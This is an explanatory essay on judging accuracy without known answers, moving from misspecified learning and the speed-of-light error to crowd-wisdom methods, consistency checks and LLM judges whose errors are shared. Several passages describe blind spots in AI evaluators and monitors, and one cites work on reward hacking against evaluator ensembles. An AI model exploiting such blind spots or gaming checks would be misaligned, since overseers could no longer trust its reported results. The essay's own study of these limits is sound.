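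One example is based on a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises them, and watches them perform again. The two scores are independent, so the feedback has no effect. A worse performance tends to follow an unusually good one, and a better performance tends to follow an unusually bad one, because the next score is likely to be nearer the average. The instructor doesn't know about this regression to the mean and attributes the change to the praise or criticism.

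Suppose scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average. The instructor wants the second score to be high, but loses reputation by criticising a good performance or praising a bad one, and the loss equals twice the performance's distance from the average. At first the instructor gives honest feedback. Students who are criticised improve by 0.80 on average, and students who are praised get worse by 0.80. The instructor concludes that criticism works better than praise by 1.60, which is enough to justify criticising anyone who scores less than 0.80 above average.

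The new policy changes who gets criticised, so the averages change and the instructor revises the policy again. The policy stops changing when the instructor criticises every performance that scores below 0.88, which covers 81% of all performances and 62% of the above-average ones. The instructor now believes that criticism raises the next score by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43. Both figures match the instructor's records, because they are the average changes among the students who were criticised and those who were praised.

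The records also contain evidence that the instructor is wrong. On their theory, the students they criticise should improve by 0.33 on average, whatever their first score. But on average, those who first scored −2 improve by 2, and those who first scored 0.5 get worse by 0.5. The instructor could see this by sorting the students by first score, but their theory gives them no reason to, just as the forecaster has no reason to look at days after rain.

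Esponda and Pouzo prove that if people's behaviour settles in such a setting, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It doesn't always settle, and they mention Yaw Nyarko's result about a monopolist who misunderstands demand and never settles on one price. Someone who kept changing their mind this way might start to wonder why. People can stay mistaken even when their model includes the truth, if they never do anything that would reveal it. Someone who wrongly thinks the café next door is terrible, and so never eats there, gets no evidence against that belief.

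### When a wrong model pays

He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, show that competition can fail to weed out wrong models when people's results depend on each other's choices, because people who misunderstand the world do not necessarily do worse than people who don't. They imagine a society in which groups with different models interact, and the groups with higher actual payoffs grow.

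A firm can earn more by misunderstanding its market. Suppose two firms with no costs each choose an output, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If both understand the market, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now suppose one firm wrongly believes that the price depends only on its own output and equals half the difference between 12 and that output. It produces 6 because that would maximize its profit if its belief were true. The best response for a rival who understands the market is to produce 3. The price is then 3, as the mistaken firm predicted, and it earns 18 while its rival earns 9.

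While such firms are rare, they mostly meet rivals who understand the market, so they earn more than the average firm and their mistake spreads. When two of them meet, they produce 12 in total, the price falls to zero and they earn nothing, so the mistake won't take over completely. He and Libgober write that the best model for invading a well-informed society resembles an "illusion of control", in which people think the outcome depends only on what they do. They also show that a wrong model can do badly when it is rare and well once it is common, because its followers learn more profitable beliefs from dealing with each other.

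This limits what anyone can conclude from the survival of a way of thinking. Yudkowsky's argument that natural selection would have eliminated minds that learn backwards still seems right, since those minds would keep making harmful mistakes. But selection acts against a false belief only when it reduces survival or reproduction, and some false beliefs do no such harm or even help.

### Testing the whole model

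Someone who suspects the truth is missing from their list of hypotheses can test the list as a whole. The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that Bayesians should alternate between estimation and criticism. During estimation, they assume the model is right and update within it. During criticism, they ask whether the data would be surprising if the model were right, which doesn't require a rival model. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended a similar practice in 2013. They recommend fitting a model, using it to simulate many data sets, and checking whether the real data look like the simulated ones.

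The weather forecaster could repeatedly simulate a thousand days of independent weather. The number of wet days would match the real record, because the forecaster took the 50% chance of a wet day from that record. But the longest wet spell would last about nine days in a typical simulation, and probably more than three weeks in the real record. The forecaster could notice this mismatch without having thought of persistent weather.

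The forecaster has to compare the right feature, because the wrong model would pass a check on the number of wet days. They also can't check everything and reject the model if anything fails, because with twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfect model would fail at least one 64% of the time. A stricter threshold would prevent most false alarms but would also miss smaller faults. If a check fails, the forecaster still has to invent a better model. No check of this kind would help the shopkeeper, because both hypotheses would produce the same simulated sales.

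### The speed of light, 1935 to 1950

Physicists who measure the constants of nature know that their models of their instruments may be wrong, so they look hard for faults and publish an estimate of how far off their results might be. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared such estimates with later, more accurate values. If the stated uncertainties had been right, about 2% of the later values would have fallen outside the physicists' 98% confidence ranges. For 306 measurements of particle properties, 7% did. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 measurements each, the proportion ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

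In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, including many from medicine and toxicology, and found that disagreements of five standard deviations occurred up to 100,000 times more often than a normal distribution implies. By contrast, in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, Taylor and Cohen (1990) found that new results had moved the values recommended in 1986 by less than twice their stated uncertainties.

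Comparing laboratories' results can reveal such errors. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that two laboratories' values for the same constant could differ by many times their stated errors. But for years comparison did not reveal the error in the speed of light, because the laboratories agreed. Isaac (2022) recounts the history in *Escape from Zanzibar*. In 1935 Francis Pease and Fred Pearson published a value of 299,774 km/s, based on nearly 3,000 observations in an experiment that Albert Michelson had begun before his death. Other physicists, using different methods, got 299,771 twice and then 299,776. Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence, was impressed by the agreement, and in 1942 recommended 299,776 ± 4. The value that physicists adopted in 1957 was 299,792.5, which differs from Birge's by about four times his stated uncertainty.

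In 1957, Birge noticed that eight earlier measurements of the speed of light, made by six investigators using four methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He suggested that physicists who got a result far from the accepted value had looked for faults in their apparatus until the result came close to it, and had then stopped looking. Anybody could have noticed the unusually close agreement in 1942 without knowing the true speed. But it was only weak evidence of a problem, because cautious physicists who overstated their errors would have produced it too, and it did not show whether the true speed was higher or lower than the accepted value.

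Radar helped expose the mistake. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by radar found that the official speed of light gave them systematically wrong distances. After the war, Carl Aslakson measured long distances for mapmaking with an American radar system called Shoran. A wrong speed of light changes every radar distance in the same proportion, as a stretched ruler would, so the distances would still have been consistent with one another. But Aslakson could compare some of them with ground surveys, and they disagreed. With Birge's value, the error was about 5.5 metres in every 100 km.

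Aslakson first looked for faults in the equipment and the calculations. As a last resort, he calculated that a speed of light of 299,792.4 km/s would remove the discrepancy. He then learned that the Army Map Service had been investigating the same problem. Mary Jane Camplair's analysis there implied a speed of 299,792.3 km/s and confirmed that the error grew with distance. Louis Essen's measurement in a metal cylinder and Erik Bergstrand's over several kilometres were also well above Birge's value.

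Isaac credits the precision of the new measurements (how closely they agreed when repeated), which made the discrepancy too large to dismiss as scatter. That seems right, but Isaac also points out that precision had given the 1935 result its authority. Birge got his small uncertainty by excluding the observations he judged bad. If he had used the spread of all of them, the modern value would have been within one and a half standard deviations. The ground surveys made the difference for Aslakson because they didn't depend on the speed of light.

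Physicists can now use blind analysis so that they don't stop looking for faults as soon as they get the expected answer. Someone shifts the data by a secret amount, and the researchers finish correcting for faults before they learn the amount. For a measurement of the muon's magnetism published in 2021, an outsider secretly altered the rate of the experiment's clock, and each of six analysis groups also worked with its own hidden shift in the data. Blind analysis removes the temptation that Birge described, but it can't remove a fault in equipment that all six groups rely on.

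Another response to a record of overconfidence is to state larger uncertainties. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) describes physicists' disagreement about whether to err on the side of safety in this way. Isaac sides with JCGM in opposing arbitrary allowances for unknown errors. Larger ranges would at least have reduced the overconfidence in Henrion and Fischhoff's figures. If Birge had written "give or take 20", his range would have included the right answer, but his recommended value of 299,776 would still have been wrong.

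## Can accuracy be measured when nobody has the right answers?

Birge had to judge measurements of the speed of light without knowing the speed of light. Hospital staff face the same difficulty when several of them examine a patient and record different findings. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from such records, even if nobody learns the patient's true condition.

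Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, for example by majority vote. The user works out how often each observer departs from those answers, then guesses the answers again, giving more weight to the observers who seemed more reliable. The user repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. This looks circular because the error rates and the answers depend on each other, but a simple case with three judges shows where the information comes from.

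### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. Each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Write p for a judge's accuracy and let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. Two judges agree when they are both right or both wrong, which happens at a rate of

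p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + a₁a₂)/2

Let the accuracies be 90%, 80% and 70%. Nobody knows these figures, but anyone can count how often the judges agree. The first and second agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 0.24

and therefore

a₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

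If a₁ is 0.8, the first judge is right 90% of the time, and the other two judges' accuracies can then be calculated. Two judges would not be enough, because 74% agreement between them fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%.

These estimates help people interpret a split vote. If the first judge says yes, the other two say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority has only a 51% chance of being right.

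*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same calculation to label data for training AI systems. Someone looking for interviews with Bernie Sanders in television recordings could combine face recognition with a search of the captions for his name, and estimate the accuracy of such rough detectors from how often they agree. In tests on streaming data, this approach beat majority voting by up to 15.7 points on F1, a common score for classification.

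### The mirror image

The calculation gives a₁², so a₁ could also be −0.8. The judges would then be right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, but they would agree as often as before, because if three good judges reversed all their answers, each pair would still agree on the same questions. More questions would make the agreement rates more precise but would never show whether the accurate or the inaccurate judges had produced them.

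Ruling out the second solution requires an assumption from outside the data. Fu and colleagues assume that their sources are better than random on average, while *Embroid* (2023), which uses a similar method, assumes this of each source. Either assumption is enough. Because all three values of a must have the same sign, it is even enough to know that one particular judge does better than chance.

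This is usually a safe assumption about doctors. A single known answer would also provide good evidence for it. If all three judges got that answer right, the probability of that result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under the first solution and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 under the second, so it is 84 times as likely under the first. But people can't assume it about every subject. The assumption excludes judges like the user of the reversed rule, who was wrong every morning.

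### Judges who learned from the same book

The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. Suppose all three judges learned the subject from one textbook and give its answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent memory errors. If the book is right on 70% of the questions, the first judge is right when they remember a correct answer or misremember a wrong one, which happens 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time.

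| Questions the book gets right | True accuracy of the three judges | How often each pair agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 74%, 66%, 62% |
| 70% | 66%, 62%, 58% | 74%, 66%, 62% |
| 0% | 10%, 20%, 30% | 74%, 66%, 62% |

The agreement rates depend only on how well the judges remember the book, so the calculation measures how faithful they are to the book. That equals their accuracy only if the book is always right. The mirror image is the extreme case, where the book is always wrong. Assuming that every judge does better than a coin flip rules out the bottom row but not the middle one, where all three judges do so but are much less accurate than they appear.

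More judges can reveal some failures of independence. Four judges have six pairwise agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, so different trios can give different estimates for the same judge. Suppose all four are right 80% of the time, but the second copies the first. The estimate of the first judge's accuracy is 100% from a trio that includes the second judge and 80% from the trio that doesn't. This discrepancy shows from the judges' answers alone that something is wrong. The shared textbook produces no such discrepancy, because every trio gives the same estimates however many judges there are.

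Questions with known answers would reveal the textbook's errors, but it would take more than one. Out of 30 questions, the first judge should get about 27 right if their accuracy is 90% and about 20 if it is 66%. The questions would also have to be typical. People tend to know the answers to easier questions, which may be the ones the book gets right.

### What logic alone can exclude

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out which scores are possible given the judges' answers, without assuming anything about the judges' independence or competence.

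One judge's answers alone rule out little about how accurate the judge is. Suppose a judge sorts ten items into two kinds, choosing A four times and B six times. Zero to four of the A answers could be right, and zero to six of the B answers. That leaves 5 × 7 = 35 possible combinations, ranging from all wrong to all right.

The more two judges disagree, the narrower the range of their possible combined scores. If they agree on 74 of 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right on each of the other 26. Their scores add up to at most 2 × 74 + 26 = 174, so they can't both have more than 87 right answers. If they agree on all 100, both could have 100 right answers, or none, or any number in between.

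Corrada-Emmanuel proposes alarms that work this way. Someone sets a minimum standard, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every grader meet it. In one example, a human panel compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, preferring the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and calling 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off at any standard above 46%, if both graders had to meet it on each of the three kinds of comparison. That figure seems too low, because if the first answer was really better 6 times and the second 15 times, with 4 ties, the same totals would allow both graders to be right on at least two thirds of each kind. A standard of 70% would still set off the alarm.

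Such an alarm resembles the bell on Neurath's sorting machine. It shows that something is wrong but not which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistakes. It also can't establish that the questions have right answers. But if they do, the judges' disagreements limit how accurate they can all be. For example, if two experts agree 80% of the time, at least one of them must be wrong at least 10% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who use experts' votes as an answer key should publish such limits, which seems sensible.

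### How many judges is a panel worth?

Real judges usually fall somewhere between complete independence and copying. If the errors of k judges are equally variable and any two correlate at r, then averaging their judgments removes error about as well as averaging those of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. This is how Arbuzov reaches the figure of 1.1 for twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9, since 12/10.9 ≈ 1.1.

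| Correlation between errors | 12 judges count as | 100 judges count as | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's work in 1965 and reviews related experiments on people. Averaging two estimates from one person helps less than averaging estimates from two people, but it helps more if the person reconsiders the question from a different premise. When people see each other's estimates, their own estimates converge without becoming more accurate. A society that debates a question until nearly everyone agrees may therefore end up with fewer effective judges than it started with.

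The effective size of a panel is hard to calculate without the right answers. The formula uses the correlation between the judges' *errors*, which may be very different from the correlation between their judgments. For example, two good thermometers with unrelated errors give highly correlated readings because the temperature changes, but two bad thermometers with the same fault may give equally correlated readings.

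### An error that leaves every score unchanged

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this point for judges who give numerical scores. Each score is the item's true quality plus the judge's error. If each item's true quality were higher by some amount, and every judge's error on that item were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same.

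Suppose three judges score a plainly written essay 5, 6 and 7, and an ornate one 7, 8 and 9. The ornate essay may be two points better, or the essays may be equally good and all three judges may overrate ornate prose by two points. No analysis of the six scores can settle which is true. Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying an error common to all the judges requires an external anchor or further assumptions in addition to their scores.

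The phrase "or further assumptions" is needed because the three-judge calculation does measure accuracy if its assumptions hold. But relying on it requires a reason to believe those assumptions, and the judges' answers may look the same whether or not the assumptions hold.

An external anchor can be imperfect and still be useful, but one imperfect anchor creates a new ambiguity. If it rates an essay three points too low, every judge seems to have rated it three points too high, so the anchor's mistakes look exactly like errors the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can solve this. Let e be a judge's error and let n₁ and n₂ be the anchors' errors. Comparing the judge with each anchor gives the differences e − n₁ and e − n₂. If all the errors average zero and are independent of one another, then over many essays

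average of (e − n₁)(e − n₂) = average of e²

and the anchors' errors drop out. The same calculation with two different judges in place of one gives the covariance of their errors, and so the correlation that the panel formula requires. The anchors' errors must really be independent, though. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, since two closely related ones might share a mistake, just as the judges do.

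Shared errors also do more harm when people choose from many options, because the option with the highest average score is often one that the judges overrate. If the panel's errors are normally distributed and average zero across the options, Afrin and Shihab's bound implies that the panel overrates its choice on average by at most √(2 ln K) times the standard deviation of its error, where K is the number of options. This limit is 2.1 standard deviations for ten options and 3.7 for a thousand. Considering more options may turn up a better one, but it also gives shared errors more chances to affect which one is chosen.

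### Asking people what others will say

In one study, most participants wrongly said yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to recover the right answer from the same group. Participants gave their own answers and predicted how others would answer, and the method chose the answer that was more popular than they had predicted. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and people who said no expected to be in the minority. The group therefore overestimated the yes vote, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

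The predictions contain information that votes and stated confidence can lack. To prove this, Prelec and colleagues built models of two questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The people in the models reason perfectly by Bayes' theorem. They know how the votes would divide if the answer were yes and if it were no, but they don't know which answer is correct.

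| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. The predictions, however, differ. In the Philadelphia model, 67% of people say yes, but 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. Nobody is certain whether it is, so everyone predicts a figure between those two, and the average prediction is higher than the actual vote. More generally, an answer gets more votes when it is true than it would if it were false, so people who allow for both possibilities underestimate the vote for the true answer.

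Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on the capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Most predictions for the general-knowledge questions were close to an even split, so the method had few chances to overturn a majority.

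The art prices show how voting can magnify a shared assumption. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and allowed for it, so the vote counted that knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes to call a work "expensive".

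McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, compared the three groups who answered the questions about capitals. The majority was wrong about some of the same states in all three groups. The surprisingly popular answer was also wrong about a few states in each group, but these differed from group to group. Using only what the participants had said, the method apparently removed a systematic error and left errors closer to noise.

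The "surprisingly popular" method can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Prelec and colleagues claim only that it finds the best answer given the evidence available to the group. If everyone had learned from the same faulty atlas that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, everyone would vote yes. "No" would get no votes, so it couldn't be more popular than people predicted.

For the method to work, the knowledgeable minority must also expect the majority to be wrong. McCoy points out that people who know something often assume others know it too. In the Philadelphia model, the third of people who answer no predict, on average, that 71% of people will answer yes. If they predicted 10% instead, the group's average prediction would fall from 81% to 60%. The actual yes vote of 67% would then be higher than predicted, so the method would choose yes, the wrong answer.

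McCoy also imagines a secret sect whose leader has told its members that the world will end tomorrow. If outsiders underestimate how many people believe this, "the world will end tomorrow" becomes the surprisingly popular answer. The method treats an unexpectedly large minority as a sign of special knowledge, but the minority may instead share false information that others don't have.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on five open language models from 2024 and 2025, asking each model every question 25 times. The method did not consistently beat a single answer from one model. The models rarely gave a correct minority answer while also predicting that it would be in the minority. On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, reversing the method's choice gave the right answer 80% of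 the time. On the other sets of questions, the reversed method did no better than chance. As with the mirror-image judges, someone can get right answers by reversing a reliably wrong signal, but only if they already know it is wrong.

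## What do consistency checks on AI models catch and miss?

Counting the errors that a check misses requires the right answers, which are usually unavailable. Researchers can do it with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, though not with a society's moral debate. They can choose questions whose answers they already know, run a check that doesn't use those answers, and then see which errors it missed. They can also ask a model the same question a hundred times in different words, with the model starting afresh each time.

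### Answers that must fit together

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing models on groups of questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers themselves. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning the tournament but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage is wrong about at least one of the two.

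Consistency checks found mistakes even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluations before and after the rotation differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a defendant bail but granted it when researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

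Removing one kind of contradiction doesn't necessarily remove others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. The share of questions on which the two probabilities were far from adding up to 1 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But serious disagreements between answers to paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and serious violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each rise is only about five questions and may be chance, but neither measure showed any improvement.

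A forecaster could also pass every check of this kind and still be badly wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance, and will pay 60p for a ticket on each outcome that is worth £1 if that outcome happens. Anyone who sells them both tickets makes 20p whatever the weather. Someone who uses the reversed rule for sunrises has coherent probabilities, so they never lose money in this way. They would lose a bet on the sunrise every morning, but the score leaves out that loss because it depends on the Sun coming up.

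### The same question asked ten times

A simpler check is to repeat a question and see whether the answer changes. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of words with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by collecting about ten answers to each question and grouping those that imply each other. In the simplest version of their measure, p is the proportion of answers in each group, and the semantic entropy is

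H = −(sum over groups of p × ln p)

They give the example of a model that sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names it as KRAS G12D. H would be 0.67 if six out of ten answers named G12C and four named G12D, and 0 if all ten agreed.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one in about 79% of comparisons. For ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as different, the figure was 69%. This makes semantic entropy a useful check, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

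Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gives the same wrong answer five times. The entropy is zero, so the answer passes as reliable. Making a model less random can make the check worse, because the check relies on variation between answers to detect errors. *HACK* (2025) reports that more of the wrong answers looked certain when researchers made some models' word choices less random.

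Rephrasing a question can expose some errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right when someone rephrases the question from those that recur under every phrasing and so can't be detected this way.

### Two models and two opposite claims

Companies often use one language model to check another's work, which doesn't help when both make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports how many of these shared mistakes can be proven without knowing the right answers. Two models each judge a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." Exactly one is true, so if both models accept the false one, they share an error.

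| What both models accept | Are they right? | Do they contradict themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Only "smaller" | Yes | No |
| "Smaller" and "larger" | No | Yes |
| Only "larger" | No | No |

Suppose the models judge 100 such pairs and share an error on 10. On 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. These 6 errors can be identified without doing any arithmetic, because a model that accepts two opposite claims must be wrong about one of them. On the other 4, both models accept only the false claim, so their verdicts look just like correct ones. The true rate of shared error is 10%, but the contradictions prove only that it is at least 6%. Gorbett and colleagues call this lower limit the consistency floor.

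They also prove that no further analysis of the verdicts could raise the floor without an assumption about which claims are true. When both models accept only "larger", their verdicts would be the same if 61 really were larger than 72. If one model accepts both claims and the other accepts only one, the first has contradicted itself but the second may be right, so their verdicts don't prove a shared error either.

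The study tested 15 models with publicly available weights, from five families, on five sets of questions. One set had no suitable opposites, so the floor covers the other four. The researchers read each model's verdict from its own yes-or-no answer and, separately, from a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here on labelled examples, that uses the model's internal activations to tell true claims from false ones. The table gives the percentage of shared errors provable from the floor, using one of the study's two types of probe.

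| Questions | Models' own answers | Own answers, corrected for saying yes too often | Probes trained on both claims | Probes trained on one claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 98% | 78% | 77% | 81% |
| Questions about a passage | 74% | 33% | 5% | 20% |
| Whether one text follows from another | 71% | 30% | 21% | 46% |
| Whether a film review is positive | 85% | 45% | 34% | 32% |

The figures in the first column are high in large part because many of the models answer yes too readily, so they accept both claims and the check catches the error. The second column shows what remains under a stricter threshold for counting an answer as yes. On the last three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted under that threshold was false, while the provable floor was only 2% to 11%.

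The two columns for probes show the effect of training for consistency. A probe that learns from both claims in each pair learns to give them opposite verdicts, so it seldom contradicts itself. On questions about a passage, the floor proved only 5% of the shared errors for these probes, and in 73% of those errors both probes had accepted only the false claim. Probes that had learned from one claim in each pair left more contradictions, and the floor proved 20%. The second type of probe showed the same pattern on all four sets of questions. Gorbett and colleagues point out that the floor of a consistently trained reader approaches zero however many errors it shares with another. A system trained until its contradictions disappear may therefore still make errors.

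Activations contain more information than verdicts do, so Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't identify a common error doesn't rule out finding one in the activations. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less confident probe had come to rejecting them. With the type of probe that worked better, a false claim ranked as more doubtful than a true one 77% of the time. Low confidence can thus reveal some errors that produce no contradiction. But the probes had learned to recognize truth from labelled examples, so the method depends on information from outside the model. A detector trained on labelled shared errors reached 82% on the kind of question it had trained on, but only about 65% on new kinds. In some cases it did much worse than chance and would have steered a reviewer away from the mistakes.

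### Does a different kind of model make different mistakes?

Choosing a checker from another developer may do little to stop both models from accepting the same false claim. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families barely changed the proportion of false claims that both models accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. The correlation between the models' errors did fall, from 0.36 to 0.26 with the first type and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the second.

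The reason is that models can share errors by coincidence. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, the proportion that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims, and if the correlation is 0.26, both accept 8.2%. Independent errors would account for 4 percentage points of either total. If the model from the other family is slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims, the total rises to 9.5%. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than one from a different family. Probes shared fewer errors than the models' own answers did (9.1% against 13.3%, after correcting for the tendency to say yes) because they were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated.

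Accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard with four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since good multiple-choice questions contain tempting wrong answers, but the overlap was larger for more accurate models, even those from different companies. Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also marks down better models when they correctly answer questions it would get wrong.

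*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some of their confident errors on difficult science questions. All four models tested got the same 6 of the 46 questions wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking each model repeatedly and then comparing GPT's answers with Claude's would still miss some errors.

Larger panels help less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. On the main set of 1,000 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for effective panel size gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 questions, and 29 of those verdicts (9%) were wrong. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

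Dawid and Skene's method of estimating error rates from agreement, together with a method that gave accurate judges more weight, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost through correlation. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so some of the 29 "errors" may be cases where the models were right and most annotators were wrong. Those cases can't be identified from the panel's verdicts.

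### Training a model on its own most coherent answers

Coherence is a useful guide to truth in some settings. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found that training a model to be coherent can make it much more accurate. Their method starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It then searches for a set of true-or-false labels that contain no simple contradictions and that the model can predict from one another.

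The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given all the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the whole set now scores better, and occasionally even if it scores worse, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

| Task | Accuracy after training on coherent labels | Accuracy after training on people's labels |
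|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers that test common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |

Even when all of the first eight labels were wrong, the method's accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected them. But when every example started with a random label, the search often got stuck in a poor solution. Whether the process corrects its errors depends on where it starts, as with Newton's method.

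The logical rules can't explain this success on their own. For example, they allow "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" to both be true and their opposites false, but they also allow the reverse. The pretrained model favors the first answer because it was trained on a vast amount of human writing and already connects harmlessness with honesty. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore calls the whole procedure semi-supervised, even though the coherence step uses no labels. C. I. Lewis similarly said that agreement among witnesses can strengthen their credibility only if they have some to begin with.

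Wen and colleagues built a task to show the limits of this method. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used the method to label which of two poems was better. The labels matched that person's preferences no more often than random guesses would, because nothing the model had learned about good poetry favored poems that mention the sun.

A more worrying failure occurs when the model has learned some other distinction that organises the examples better than truth does. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods that don't use known correct answers, including a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method followed the statements'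 political leaning more closely than their accuracy. Sorting statements into left and right gives consistent labels, so checking for contradictions does not reveal the mistake. In another test, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points.

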